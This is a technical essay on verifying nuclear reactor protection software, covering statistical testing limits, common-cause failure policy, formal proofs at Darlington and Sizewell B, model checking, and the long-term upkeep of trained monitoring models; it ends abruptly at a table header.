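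Later work has not removed the limit. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000) describes the levels that one can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest". Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but not at a level low enough for avionics. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the standard acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

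The NRC has looked for other ways to estimate software failure probabilities. Its contractors tried simulations that include timing, models of how a system moves between states, and fault trees, but none of the studies had enough failure data. In a separate programme funded by the US Department of Energy, researchers combined Bayesian statistics with methods for estimating human error and calculated a software failure probability of 1.87 in 10,000 for a reactor trip system. Liu and Ma consider work of this kind unsuitable for licensing decisions because it depends on assumed values. The industry's equipment database records how often pumps and valves have to operate but has no such count for software, so analysts can't turn a number of software failures into a probability.

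### Why four channels do not protect against shared software

Redundancy is very effective against independent failures. Take a two-out-of-four system in which each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, close to the analog figure above. The system misses a trip only if at least three channels fail together:

4 × (0.001)³ × 0.999 + (0.001)⁴ ≈ 0.000000004.

That is about 4 missed trips in a billion demands.

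Now suppose all four channels run the same program, and the program contains a defect that 1 demand in 10,000 triggers. The channels measure the same pressure and calculate the same result, so all four fail at once, as would eight. The system's failure probability becomes about 1 in 10,000, some 25,000 times higher than the voting calculation gives.

Analysts describe this with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that affect all its redundant copies at once. For hardware it is usually a few per cent. A Norwegian handbook for the offshore industry uses 3% for hardwired safety systems and 5% for programmable ones. If each channel fails 1 time in 1,000, a 5% beta factor gives 1 missed trip in 20,000 from shared causes, so these account for most of the failure probability even for hardware. For identical software modules, analysts often set beta at 100%.

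The result then depends largely on the assumption. In an NRC study of a digital system that starts emergency cooling, the calculated probability that the system would be unavailable was 1.7 in a million with a beta factor of 1% and 42 in a million with a beta factor of 20%. The analysts had to assume both beta factors because they had no field data.

A second system of a different design can greatly improve reliability and reduce the testing needed to show it. If the first system fails once in 10,000 demands and an independent backup fails once in 100, both fail together once in a million. Testing that combined figure directly would take 4.6 million demands, but testing the two systems separately takes about 46,500. This reduction in testing depends on the systems failing independently. If a tenth of the first system's failures also disable the backup, the combined figure is only about 1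 in 100,000. Butler and Finelli warned that, at very high reliability, experiments cannot confirm that separately written programs fail independently, and that the arguments for simply assuming it are weak.

### The NRC's policy on common-cause failure

The NRC has dealt with this problem by assuming that the shared failure happens and asking how the plant would cope. Its staff proposed this approach in April 1993 in SECY-93-087, a paper to the five-member Commission, which settled the policy that July. For each event in the plant's safety analysis, the applicant had to assume that a common-cause failure occurred at the same time. The analysis could use realistic ("best-estimate") methods instead of deliberately pessimistic ones. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means, unlikely to suffer the same failure, of performing that function or another adequate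 one. The diverse means did not have to be safety-related. The control room also needed separate displays and manual controls for critical functions such as stopping the chain reaction and cooling the core.

In the feedwater example, the analyst would assume that the trip software in all four channels fails just as the pumps stop. The plant passes if, say, a separate trip circuit or an operator using a manual switch can still shut the reactor down in time.

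Branch Technical Position 7-19, part of the Standard Review Plan, turns this policy into instructions for NRC reviewers. Revision 8, *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2021), explains that, except in very simple designs, software can fail in too many ways for anyone to test it fully or predict every failure. Traditional analysis can't predict how likely a common-cause failure is, but engineers can work out its consequences. The NRC therefore treats such failures as beyond the design basis, outside the set of events for which a plant must meet the usual strict design rules. Revision 8 also lets reviewers apply less scrutiny to systems less important to safety.

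The industry objected that the policy relied too heavily on diversity. Campbell (2022) made this case for the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's American trade association, in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*. Criterion 22 requires "design techniques, such as functional diversity", which Campbell read as allowing other techniques too. Diversity adds cost and complexity, and it may not help if engineers build both systems from the same mistaken requirements, because each would then pass its tests while doing the wrong thing. *Protecting Against Digital Common-Cause Failure* (2010), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, had made a similar argument. It recommended defensive design, such as simple and repetitive program behaviour that keeps unusual conditions from arising, with diversity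 added where necessary.

Mistakes in the requirements seriously limit what testing can show, but they also limit most of the alternatives. Software that correctly implements a wrong requirement will pass tests based on it, and a formal proof would not reveal the mistake either, though proof can complement testing in other ways. A backup that measures something different, such as coolant temperature instead of pressure, gives some protection because its requirements differ.

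In August 2022 the NRC staff asked the Commission to widen the policy. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (SECY-22-0076; Dorman, 2022) proposed that applicants could use risk assessment to show that a common-cause failure is not significant, or that design measures other than diversity deal with it adequately. If an applicant could show neither, the plant would still need a diverse means.

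Applicants could assume a pessimistic failure probability and calculate how much the risk of core damage would rise. However, the staff would not approve a case for a highly safety-significant system that relied on a calculated reduction in that probability from better design. Dorman explained that there was too little experience to give confidence in such figures. Good design can still support an application without a claimed numerical reduction.

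The Commission approved the proposal with edits on 25 May 2023, according to the NRC. The edited text, the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, lets applicants use best-estimate methods, risk assessment or both. The staff had wanted to keep the requirement for independent control-room displays and manual controls, but the Commission added that an applicant may propose a different approach if the design has a commensurate level of safety. When commenters later asked the NRC staff to limit Branch Technical Position 7-19 to safety-related equipment, the staff refused because the Commission's decision refers to digital instrumentation and control systems in general. On 5 March 2026 the NRC released drafts of two further volumes, *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*.

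### Does a good field record settle the matter?

The industry also argues that digital equipment has performed well. Campbell reported that one utility cut reactor trips associated with feedwater control by 95% after digital upgrades at its boiling water reactors, and those associated with turbine control by 83%. At its pressurised water reactors, trips associated with turbine control fell by 74%. This is a safety benefit, since fewer upsets mean fewer demands on the protection system. But these figures are for control equipment that runs all the time, and they do not measure how often a protection system would fail to act.

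The NRC report summarises a review by EPRI researchers of 322 digital problems at American plants between 1987 and 2006. Of the 49 that involved safety-related systems, 27 involved a defect shared by more than one redundant channel, but none of these disabled a whole system. The software flaw that came closest to doing so was in an automatic self-test. It could have blocked the signal to start emergency cooling, though operators could have started it by hand. Shared defects were common, but conditions rarely triggered them in every channel at once. The researchers cautioned that safety systems have to act so seldom that there are too few data on failures to act for statistical analysis.

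NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (2021) concludes that developing both platform and application under the standard IEC 61508 gives reasonable assurance against software common-cause failures. A platform is the general-purpose hardware and software on which engineers build a specific application, such as a reactor trip. EPRI reviewed software-based platforms that manufacturers had developed to SIL 3 of that standard, with more than 1.6 billion combined hours of operation, and found no evidence of a software common-cause failure.

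The zero-failure rule gives a way to test this. If the hours count individual units, 1.6 billion hours is about 182,500 years of operation. If each unit also has to act once a year, and units work in groups of four that face the same demands, the record contains about 45,600 separate demands without a shared failure. That supports a shared-failure probability of just over 1 in 10,000 per demand at 99% confidence. On these favourable assumptions, the field record supports a claim at about the conventional limit for software, but not a stronger one.

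The assumptions may well be too generous. Many industrial safety systems act less than once a year, and the total combines different platforms, so the evidence for any one of them is weaker. Finding no evidence of a failure is also a lower standard than checking that the system worked on every demand. Such records can be incomplete. According to the NRC report, 61% of software-related events in the American nuclear industry's own database have no known cause. Even a platform that meets its SIL 3 target is allowed up to 1 failure in 1,000 demands.

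The larger difficulty is the step from platform to application. The application program, which engineers write for a particular plant, contains the trip limits, the voting and the response to a failed sensor. A new application program has no operating hours.

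## How has conventional protection software been formally proved?

The proof of the two-out-of-four voting logic needed only 16 cases. A trip whose output depends on its own previous state takes slightly more work to prove.

### A pressure trip proved case by case

Suppose one channel must trip when the pressure reaches 160 bar and reset only when it falls below 158. In between, the channel keeps the state it already had, so that a reading hovering near the limit does not switch the trip on and off. Engineers call this gap a deadband. The specification fits in a table:

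| Pressure p (bar) | Trip signal after this pass |
|---|---|
| p ≥ 160 | On |
| 158 ≤ p < 160 | Same as after the last pass |
| p < 158 | Off |

The table needs two checks before anyone looks at a program. Its rows must cover every pressure, and they do, because any pressure is at least 160, below 158, or in between. No pressure may fall in two rows, and none does, because 158 is less than 160. If someone had swapped the two limits, a reading of 159 would have met the conditions for both tripping and resetting the channel.

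The program is one line long, and the `trip` on its right-hand side is the value from the last pass:

```
trip = (p >= 160) or (trip and p >= 158)
```

The proof has one case for each row of the table. If p is at least 160, the first bracket is true and the trip comes on, whatever the stored value. If p is at least 158 but less than 160, the first bracket is false and the condition `p >= 158` is true, so the second bracket reduces to the stored value. If p is below 158, both brackets are false and the trip goes off. All three results match the table.

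This covers a single pass. If the program and the specification start in the same state and agree on every pass, they agree after one pass, and therefore after two, and so on for as long as the computer runs.

If the programmer had typed `p > 160`, the argument for the first row would fail at p = 160. If the channel had not already tripped, both brackets would be false, so the trip would stay off even though the table requires it to come on. The failed step gives the engineer the exact reading and stored state that expose the mistake.

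Random testing would probably miss it. A 16-bit reading has 65,536 possible values, and only one of them is wrong. The chance that 1,000 random tests include it is

1 − (1 − 1/65,536)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.5%,

and even then the program gives the wrong answer only if the channel was untripped beforehand. It would take about 45,000 tests to have an even chance of hitting the value. A good tester would deliberately try exactly 160 and find the mistake with one test, because programmers often slip at limits. But that depends on someone suspecting the right place, and the proof does not.

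### Darlington's first proof

In June 1982 Canada's nuclear regulator, then the Atomic Energy Control Board, told the utility Ontario Hydro that it had no objection in principle to shutdown systems run by computers. By 1987 its staff could not tell from the documents for the Darlington plant whether the software met its requirements. They hired David Parnas, a software researcher at Queen's University, who recommended rewriting it. Ontario Hydro refused, because the code had a good history and new code might contain new mistakes. According to Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), in *International Survey of Industrial Applications*, the two sides settled the dispute in 1989 by agreeing to inspect the existing code mathematically.

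Asmis, who had directed the division that decided whether to accept such software, gives the regulator's reasons in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*. Engineers test a reactor's containment building at 1.15 times its design load and can then expect it to hold at every lower pressure. Testing software gives no such assurance, and redundant channels and separately written programs can't be relied on to make up for that.

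Three teams did the work. One rewrote the requirements as mathematical tables. Another read each routine in the code and produced a table that gave its outputs directly in terms of its inputs. For example, a routine might subtract 158 from the pressure p, store the result as x and turn the trip on if x is at least 2. Its table would show only that the trip comes on when p ≥ 160. The third team compared the two sets of tables. They had no proof software and used Microsoft Excel to lay out the code tables.

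Darlington's shutdown programs were small. The first system drops rods into the core, and its program had 1,362 executable lines of FORTRAN and 1,185 of assembler, a language close to the processor's own instructions. With comments, it ran to about 22,000 lines. The second system injects a neutron-absorbing liquid and was programmed in Pascal and assembler. Even so, the inspection took an estimated 35 person-years and filled 25 three-inch binders for each system. One consultant hired for six weeks stayed for nearly ten months. The regulator licensed the plant for full power in February 1990, when the second inspection ended.

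People involved disagreed about what the inspection had found. Parnas told the survey that the inspection exposed a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed. The error came from an ambiguity in the documents and had since been corrected. Ontario Hydro and the developer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), maintained that nobody had discovered a safety-related problem. Craigen and colleagues concluded that an earlier version of the software had contained safety-related discrepancies and that the licensed version had no known ones.

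The regulator wrote that the software was acceptable for the present but unsuitable in the longer term, and asked for a redesign. The licence allowed no changes to the software in the meantime. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011) explain in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* that any change might have meant repeating the whole inspection.

### Darlington's second proof

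The utility finished the redesign in early 1999. This time its engineers wrote the requirements and the design as tables from the start, in an ordinary word processor. A tool then converted the tables into input for PVS, a program from the research institute SRI International that helps people construct proofs and checks each step. Lawford, Froebel and Moum (2001), in *Application of Tabular Methods to the Specification and Verification*, set out what the engineers had to prove:

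REQ = OUT ∘ SOF ∘ IN

REQ is the required response to conditions in the plant. IN converts a physical quantity into a number the computer can read, SOF is what the software does with that number, and OUT converts the result into a signal to the equipment. A coolant temperature of 500.3 kelvin might arrive as 3.4 volts and become 500 in the program. Carrying out IN, SOF and OUT in order must give the same result as REQ. The engineers split this equation into many small blocks and proved each one separately.

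Some trips apply only at high reactor power, so the program switches them in above one power level and out below another. In one of three simplified examples drawn from real blocks, a designer replaced several nearly identical tables with one general routine that took the two levels as inputs. PVS could not prove that the rows never overlapped, and the failed proof led to a case in which the two levels were equal. The designer had assumed, without writing it down, that the switch-in level was always higher. That was true of the existing trips, but somebody reusing the routine later might not have known about the assumption.

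Another block was a pressure trip like the one above, with a limit of 2,450 units and a deadband of 50. The computer rounded each reading down to a whole number. If the channel had tripped and the pressure then fell to 2,400.5, the requirement was to stay tripped, but the program read 2,400 and reset. No program working from rounded readings could meet this requirement exactly. The sensors were accurate only to within 5 units, so the difference was harmless. But the tools could not yet handle tolerances, so the engineers had to justify the difference by hand.

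The last example involved a status flag that the computer sent every five seconds to indicate whether the channel had tripped. The program cleared the flag after sending it. If the pressure then stayed in the deadband, the channel remained tripped while the flag indicated that it had not. The developers hadn't considered this sequence. Lawford and colleagues accept that thorough testing of the routine should have caught the mistake, but the proof caught it before anyone had written the code.

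Excluding comments and blank lines, one system had about 12,000 lines of code and the other about 17,000. Engineers who had never used PVS took a week-long course. One person then needed less than two weeks per system to do the block proofs and document the discrepancies. Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, report that PVS verified most of the functional requirements and that the engineers argued timing by hand. The proofs concerned the design. To check the code, reviewers derived tables from it without looking at the design, then compared the tables with the design.

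### Sizewell B

Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, describes a static analysis, which examines a program without running it. As the title indicates, the analysis was done after the software was written. Ulbrich (2024) summarises the analysts' method and findings in *Fallstudie*, a lecture at the Technical University of Dortmund.

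The analysts used MALPAS, a set of tools from a research establishment of the British defence ministry. They analysed about 100,000 lines of code, including the program's operating system, communications and self-tests. They first translated the program into MALPAS's own language, which has no pointers (variables that hold the address of other data), so they had to replace each pointer with the data it referred to, partly by hand. They then worked through one procedure at a time, starting with those that call no others. After verifying a procedure, they could use a short statement of its behaviour in place of its code wherever another procedure called it.

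For each procedure, the analysts wrote down what must be true before it runs and what must be true afterwards. MALPAS then checked by algebra that if the first condition held, the code would make the second true. If the algebra became too complex to simplify, the analysts had to write the same condition another way.

The analysts sent Nuclear Electric, the plant's owner, about 2,000 comments. None identified a possible malfunction of the protection system. About 40% led to changes in the requirements or specifications, 8% led to non-critical changes in the code, and the remaining 52% needed no action.

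A separate study compared the source code with the machine code in the plant's memory chips, because a compiler can introduce errors into a correct program. Analysts translated both into the MALPAS language and checked that the machine code met conditions taken from the source. They found eleven differences, one of which was a serious defect in the compiler. This evidence is weaker than the rest because, according to Ulbrich, the result leaked and was never officially published.

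All the independent checking of Sizewell B's software took an estimated 250 person-years, and Westinghouse, which designed the reactor, had already spent about as much effort. The 250 person-years included document reviews and about 55,000 random tests as well as the MALPAS work, so the proof took only part of that effort.

The checking did not convince the British Computer Society. In an open letter reported in *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993), the society called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in such a long program. It saw gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, and suggested upgrading the non-computerised backup system. Nuclear Electric's manager for control and instrumentation replied that the plant's overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. The reply is consistent with the primary system's target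 of one failure in 10,000 demands, which allows for some remaining errors, but a proof with gaps is hard to convert into a failure probability.

Analysts later applied MALPAS to the protection software at Temelín in the Czech Republic. Modern Power Systems reported in 2020 that the engineering company Atkins would also use it at Hinkley Point C, a plant under construction in England. Atkins expected this to be the largest proof yet completed with MALPAS, and planned a trial analysis first to settle the method.

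### Model checking in Finland and Korea

Engineers in Finland and Korea have relied more on model checking, in which a computer explores every state a system can reach. The engineer describes the system's states, the ways it can move between them, and a property that must always hold, such as "if two channels read 160 bar or more, the breakers receive a trip signal on the same pass". The tool either confirms that the property holds or produces a sequence of inputs that violates it.

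Four channels of the pressure trip are easy to check. Each stores one on-off value and reads a pressure in one of three ranges, which gives 2⁴ × 3⁴ = 1,296 combinations. Timers make checking much harder. A ten-second delay, counted in 50-millisecond passes, has 200 steps, so three independent delays multiply the number of combinations by 8 million, to about 10 billion. Many model checkers therefore describe large sets of states with a single formula instead of listing them.

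Sequences matter most when logic has memory. For example, a program might let an operator press a reset button after a trip, and handle the button after checking the pressure. At 165 bar, the first pass turns the trip on. If the operator presses the button during the next pass, the program turns the trip off while the pressure is still too high. A test that tries the button only at normal pressure would miss this error, but a model checker would produce the two-pass sequence that causes it.

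VTT, Finland's state-owned research centre, has used model checking on plant logic since the late 2000s, for the Finnish regulator and for plant owners. Engineers usually draw this logic as function block diagrams, connecting standard boxes for comparisons, "and", "or" and time delays. VTT's analysts turn the diagram into a model and derive the properties to check from the plant's requirements. They have found design errors that earlier checks had missed, including some that could start equipment needlessly.

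Korea developed its own digital protection system in the 2000s under a national programme called KNICS. Researchers wrote requirements in NuSCR, a notation that adds state diagrams and timing to tables like those at Darlington. They also translated the function block diagrams into Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits, so they could use model checkers built for circuit design. The same tools could compare two versions of a diagram and show whether a revision had changed its behaviour.

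This route also suits programmable logic chips, which contain many simple circuits that an engineer connects to perform a fixed task. Wassyng and colleagues reported in 2011 that manufacturers were trying these chips in new plants and as replacements for analog equipment. The chips can carry out a trip without an operating system or a stored program, which removes much of what the Sizewell analysts had to examine. However, the engineer's description is converted into connections on the chip by design software, which can make mistakes, as a compiler can. An equivalence checker can compare the resulting circuit with the description. Engineers must show separately that every signal settles before the next tick of the chip's clock.

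### Why these programs could be proved

Formal proof was feasible mainly because Canada and Britain kept protection separate from control. A plant's control system has so many functions that nobody can guard against all its failures, but the shutdown systems only have to stop the reactor. The redesigned software for Darlington's first shutdown system had 84 inputs and 27 outputs (Wassyng and Lawford, 2003, *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*). Wassyng and colleagues argue that combining safety and control makes a system much too complex to guarantee.

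The programs also repeat a fixed cycle. Wilson's *Writing Software To Control Sizewell* describes Sizewell B's software as an endless loop with fixed timing, held in read-only memory. Engineers can prove one pass of such a loop and extend the result to all later passes, as in the pressure example. The programmers of Darlington's redesign went further and wrote each routine to read all its inputs, then do its calculations, then send its outputs, because the mathematics could otherwise become much harder.

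These programs do not learn. Their limits are constants, and Darlington's engineers proved parts of the design for a range of values of each constant, so the plant can later change a limit within its range without a new proof. There is no obvious way to do the same for a neural network that is retrained.

Finally, each project had written requirements to prove the software against, though those at Darlington and Sizewell needed a good deal of repair first. Dominic Chan, the AECL engineer in charge of turning the first system's requirements into mathematics, recommended this step because it made the requirements clearer without excessive effort. He thought the proofs themselves added little beyond convincing the regulator.

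### What the proofs left open

A proof can't detect a wrong requirement. At Darlington, the reasons for some decisions made 15 to 20 years earlier had been lost, so in at least one case, Wassyng and Lawford report, the engineers carried over a requirement that later turned out to be problematic. The NRC's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems* lists inadequate requirements among the hazards of digital safety systems, and notes that these systems malfunction more often because of how people design and develop them than because of physical causes.

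Mathematical notation does not remove every ambiguity. Darlington's requirements stated how finely the computer had to track changes in each measurement, but it was unclear how this applied to some intermediate calculations. One group decided that no limit applied, and another that no tolerance was allowed. Both cited the precision of the mathematics, and the designers produced something significantly different from what the verifiers expected.

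Timing remained the hardest part. After thirteen years on the project, Wassyng and Lawford still thought their methods handled logic much better than time-dependent behavior. This was a serious gap because trip systems have strict time limits, and the engineers had to fill it with manual arguments and tests.

In the Darlington equation, IN and OUT describe the hardware and sensors. The proof assumes that the sensors and converters behave as described. The designers added self-checks and arranged for most hardware failures to lead to a safe state, but this made the system considerably more complex.

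Compilers and proof tools can also contain errors. No compiler had been proved correct when Sizewell B's software was written, and Ulbrich points out that there is still no proved toolchain that includes the assembler and linker, which complete the conversion into machine code. The Sizewell comparison reduced this risk but had a weakness. MALPAS treated 8-, 16- and 32-bit integers as one type, so analysts had to add by hand the point at which a number becomes too large for its storage. If a theorem prover has not itself been verified, Wassyng and colleagues recommend further evidence, such as a second proof with a different tool.

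### Was the proof worth the cost?

The case against rests mainly on the first Darlington inspection. Ontario Hydro had expected to save about 1 million Canadian dollars by using computers for shutdown, but the computer systems cost about C$16 million, a quarter of which went on verification. The delay to the licence cost much more. Craigen and colleagues put it at two to three months at least, and each month cost C$20 million in interest, for a total of C$40 million to C$60 million. Some managers became reluctant to replace other hardware with software, even where the change made economic and technical sense, because they could not predict the cost of licensing it. Both the utility and AECL believed the software was of adequate quality before the inspection began. Sizewell B also gives the critics some support, because a very large effort there found no possible malfunction.

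Defenders say the first inspection was expensive because engineers had to reconstruct the requirements and invent the method while a finished power station waited. Parnas said that his proposed rewrite would have shortened the work, and he was certain that the regulator would have kept withholding the licence without the inspection. He also mentioned vibration and bearing problems that had delayed the station, so the software may not account for the whole cost. Wassyng and colleagues say it is misleading to judge the approach by that first attempt, since the redesign made verification part of development from the start.

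The proofs took two weeks per system, a small part of the total effort. Each redesigned system needed about 400 pages of requirements, over 500 pages of design and a verification report of over 600 pages. The utility also had to write its own standards and tools, and its engineers spent about two years on their first attempt at the method for dividing the software into modules. Wassyng and Lawford attribute the project's success mainly to the quality of its staff and the utility's willingness to pay for it.

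The regulator already required many of the documents a proof needs. Once engineers have a precise specification and a design written to match it, proving that the two agree takes fairly little work. Most of the work is in producing the specification, and a project that begins without one must write it before the proof can start.

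## What do decades of operation ask of a program or a trained model?

A proof or a test record describes a system as it was when engineers finished checking it. The plant may then keep the system for 30 or 40 years, while suppliers close, staff retire and the plant changes.

### Licences of 60, 80 and perhaps 100 years

The Atomic Energy Act limits a first American operating licence to 40 years. According to the NRC, the reasons for the limit were antitrust and financial, not safety. But engineers designed some components for 40 years of service, so an owner seeking renewal must show how the plant will manage ageing. Each renewal currently extends the licence by up to 20 years. Nearly all operating American plants have renewed once, to 60 years. Joule Post's *25 US Nuclear Reactors Now Hold 80-Year Licenses After 16 Won Approval* (2026) counts 25 reactors licensed for 80 years in a fleet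 of 94.

World Nuclear News' *US NRC clears St Lucie 1 and 2 for 80-years operation* lists the three Oconee units among the reactors cleared to run for 80 years. Oconee's first unit received its licence in 1973, so its 80 years end in 2053. The protection computers installed at Oconee in 2011 will be 42 years old by then if nobody replaces them.

The licensing proposal of July 2026 would raise the maximum renewal to 40 years. A plant now between its 40th and 60th years could then apply to run for 100 years in total, and one already licensed for 80 years could later apply for 120. The first unit at Limerick, which has a newly approved digital system, is licensed to 2044, and one 40-year renewal would extend that to 2084.

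When the NRC wrote its renewal rule in 1991, it chose a 20-year renewal period partly so that it could check the current understanding of ageing at each renewal. It now says that owners detect and fix ageing problems in time, and that it has found no fundamental gap that existing processes can't handle. Mike Franovich, an NRC research director, argued that the agency was simply applying decades of knowledge, as Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports. But the NRC's guidance on ageing stops at 80 years, so an applicant seeking to operate for longer would have to consider what the guidance leaves out.

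In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), the attorneys general of eleven states asked the NRC to withdraw the whole proposal. They called the 45-day comment period, which closed on 31 August, far too short for a rule of this scope, and objected to the NRC handing safety decisions to plant owners. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. The NRC had not issued the rule by early December 2026, so the limit is still 20 years per renewal.

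Under a separate rule, the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would no longer automatically review renewal applications. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December.

Licence renewal reviews cover long-lived parts that work without moving or changing state, such as the reactor vessel, the concrete containment and cables. The regulation explicitly excludes circuit boards, relays and pressure transmitters. The NRC focused on passive parts because they generally lack performance indicators that staff can easily monitor. That reasoning suits a relay better than a program, because a software defect has no visible effect until some input triggers it. A trip computer isn't re-examined when the NRC renews the plant's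 licence, and depends on the tests, maintenance and change control that apply throughout the plant's life.

### Keeping an old program running

The computer that runs a program wears out, even though the program doesn't. Suppose a protection system has 16 processor boards, each of which fails on average once in 50 years, and the manufacturer is about to stop making them. Over 20 years the plant should expect 6.4 failures, and needs 13 spares for a 99% chance of not running out. Over 40 years it should expect 12.8 failures and needs 22 spares. This assumes that boards in storage do not deteriorate, which is optimistic over decades.

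A plant that runs out of a part may have to buy from resellers, where it is harder to be sure the part is genuine. The attorneys general cite a 2022 investigation by the NRC's Inspector General, which found counterfeit parts at a plant in the Midwest. Three of the four plant owners the investigators sampled did not track counterfeit parts in their programmes for correcting defects.

Engineers must also remain able to change the program, which requires its source code, the original compiler and linker, and a computer that can still run those tools. A newer compiler would produce different machine code from the same source, so the owner would have to repeat any check of the machine code against the source, like the one at Sizewell B.

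People's knowledge is harder to archive, and at Darlington the reasons for some requirements were forgotten. An engineer who installs a system at 30 will probably have retired before the system is 40 years old.

A good specification helps with all of this. The table for the pressure trip, with its limits of 160 and 158 bar, doesn't refer to any processor or programming language. Engineers in 2060 could write a new program for a new computer and prove it against the same table without understanding the old code.

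Technicians test each channel at regular intervals. With four channels, each tested once a quarter, a single trip function goes through 1,280 tests in 80 years. In analog equipment, these tests catch trip limits that have drifted as components age. A digital comparison such as `p >= 160` does not drift, so the later tests mainly check the sensor and the hardware.

### Who has to approve a change?

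Under 10 CFR 50.59, an owner may change the plant without prior NRC approval if the change passes eight tests and does not alter the technical specifications, the part of the licence that sets trip limits and test intervals, among other things. A change fails one of these tests if it would more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction, and another if it could cause a malfunction with a different result from any evaluated in the plant's safety report. If the change fails any test, the owner needs a licence amendment.

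Replacing a worn relay with an identical one passes review easily, but replacing the analog comparators in all four channels with identical software may not, because one defect could disable all four. The original safety report may not have covered that failure.

The rule applies to a trained model in the same way, but much depends on how the plant uses the model. If a pump monitor only advises maintenance staff and the safety report doesn't mention it, the owner can normally retrain it under the plant's own procedures. But if the plant takes safety credit for the monitor, for example by testing the pump less often because it is monitored, the owner has to show that retraining causes no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an undetected pump failure. To show this, the owner needs to know how many faults the retrained monitor would miss.

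### How a plant drifts away from its model

The pump network's estimates are based on months of data from one pump, and they reflect the condition of the pump and its sensors during those months. Drift is a slow change in the plant or its sensors that makes such a model less accurate. Operators have published little about how fast their models lose accuracy, so the figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the bearing temperature is 5 °C above the network's estimate.

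Sensors drift as they age. If the bearing sensor reads half a degree lower each year, it reads 2 degrees low after four years. A bearing that is 6 degrees too hot then shows a gap of only 4 degrees, and the monitor raises no alarm. An upward drift produces false alarms.

Recalibration can also cause trouble. Suppose engineers fitted the model while the sensor was reading 2 degrees low. Once technicians correct the sensor, a healthy bearing reads 2 degrees above the estimate, and a further rise of 3 degrees sets off the alarm. Every estimate also depends on all 20 readings, so a change in one sensor can shift the estimates for the others.

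A replacement pump is a bigger change. If the new bearing normally runs 4 degrees cooler, it has to warm by 9 degrees before the monitor responds. Engineers can collect data from the new pump and refit the model, but this takes months. If the pump arrived with a manufacturing fault, the training data will contain the fault and the new model will treat it as normal.

American reactors refuel every 18 or 24 months. Each new core has a different arrangement of fresh and used fuel, which changes the readings of the detectors in and around it. The fuel affects a coolant pump less, but a few months of pump data still cover only part of a fuel cycle and perhaps one season of cooling-water temperatures.

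Owners can also get approval for a power uprate, which can raise a reactor's licensed power by as much as 20%. The feedwater pumps then have to deliver more water than at any time in the training data. A network of the kind described earlier is made of straight-line pieces, so beyond its data it continues along a straight line. Suppose a feedwater pump's power rises with the cube of its flow, and the network matches it at 90% and 100% of the original flow. At 115%, the line through those points gives 141% of the pump's original power, but a healthy pump draws 152%, so the monitor would report a fault that doesn't exist.

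Some of these changes affect the trip program too. A drifting pressure sensor impairs it just as badly, and an uprate may require new limits. But engineers can trace the program's limit to a safety analysis and tell whether a change in the plant affects it, whereas they have to measure the effect on the pump model.

### Freeze the model or retrain it?

Test results from a frozen model's first year still hold for the model in its thirtieth, because its formula has not changed. The formula is also easy to preserve. The pump network, for example, needs 430 numbers and a few lines of arithmetic, which would fit on a few sheets of paper.

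Technicians could test the monitor every quarter by replaying recorded bearing faults, much as the Canadian trip computers processed stored test data. A frozen network would pass every time for 40 years, because neither the formula nor the recording changes. The replay would show that the computer still works, but it would miss all of the drift described above. To detect the drift, staff need fresh readings from a pump that they know by other means to be healthy.

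The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in 2025, treats maintenance and quality monitoring as a stage of an AI system's life cycle that follows deployment.

Retraining removes the accumulated drift, but it can also hide a real fault. For example, a bearing might warm by half a degree a month as it wears. If a simple model estimates the temperature as the average of its training data, and engineers retrain it every month on the previous six months, the gap between reading and estimate stays between 1.5 and 2 degrees. After two years the bearing is 12 degrees hotter, but the monitor has never raised an alarm. Without retraining, it would have raised one after ten months.

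Retraining also creates a new design, so the old test results no longer apply. If engineers retrain after every 18-month fuel cycle, they will produce about 27 versions in 40 years.

A computer can replay the recorded faults in seconds to test each version, but the tests support only weak claims. If the plant has 20 recorded faults and the new version catches all of them, the result shows with 99% confidence only that it misses no more than about 1 fault in 5. Tests of the next version will use the same 20 faults, plus any that have occurred since.

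Repeated use of the same faults weakens even this evidence. A version that truly catches 80% of faults has only a 1.2% chance of catching all 20. But suppose the engineers train 40 versions from different random starting values and keep any that passes. If each version's misses are independent, the chance that at least one of these poor versions passes is

1 − (1 − 0.8²⁰)⁴⁰ ≈ 37%.

An owner could set the training procedure in advance, limit the number of training attempts and record every failure. A reviewer could then examine the procedure once instead of starting again with each version. That would make retraining more manageable, though each new version would still need its own check against the plant's current condition.

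Freezing the model therefore suits a plant that changes little and whose staff will notice when it does change. Where the plant changes often, retraining is probably unavoidable. A sensible compromise is to run both versions, so that the frozen one can still reveal a slow fault that the retrained one has learned to treat as normal.

### Rebuilding the same model decades later

The 430 numbers are enough to run the network, but not to establish where they came from. An inspector may want to confirm that the declared data produced them, and engineers may want to repeat the original training with a single change, such as a corrected sensor, to see its effect. Both tasks require the plant to archive the whole training run.

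| What to archive | What can go wrong without it |
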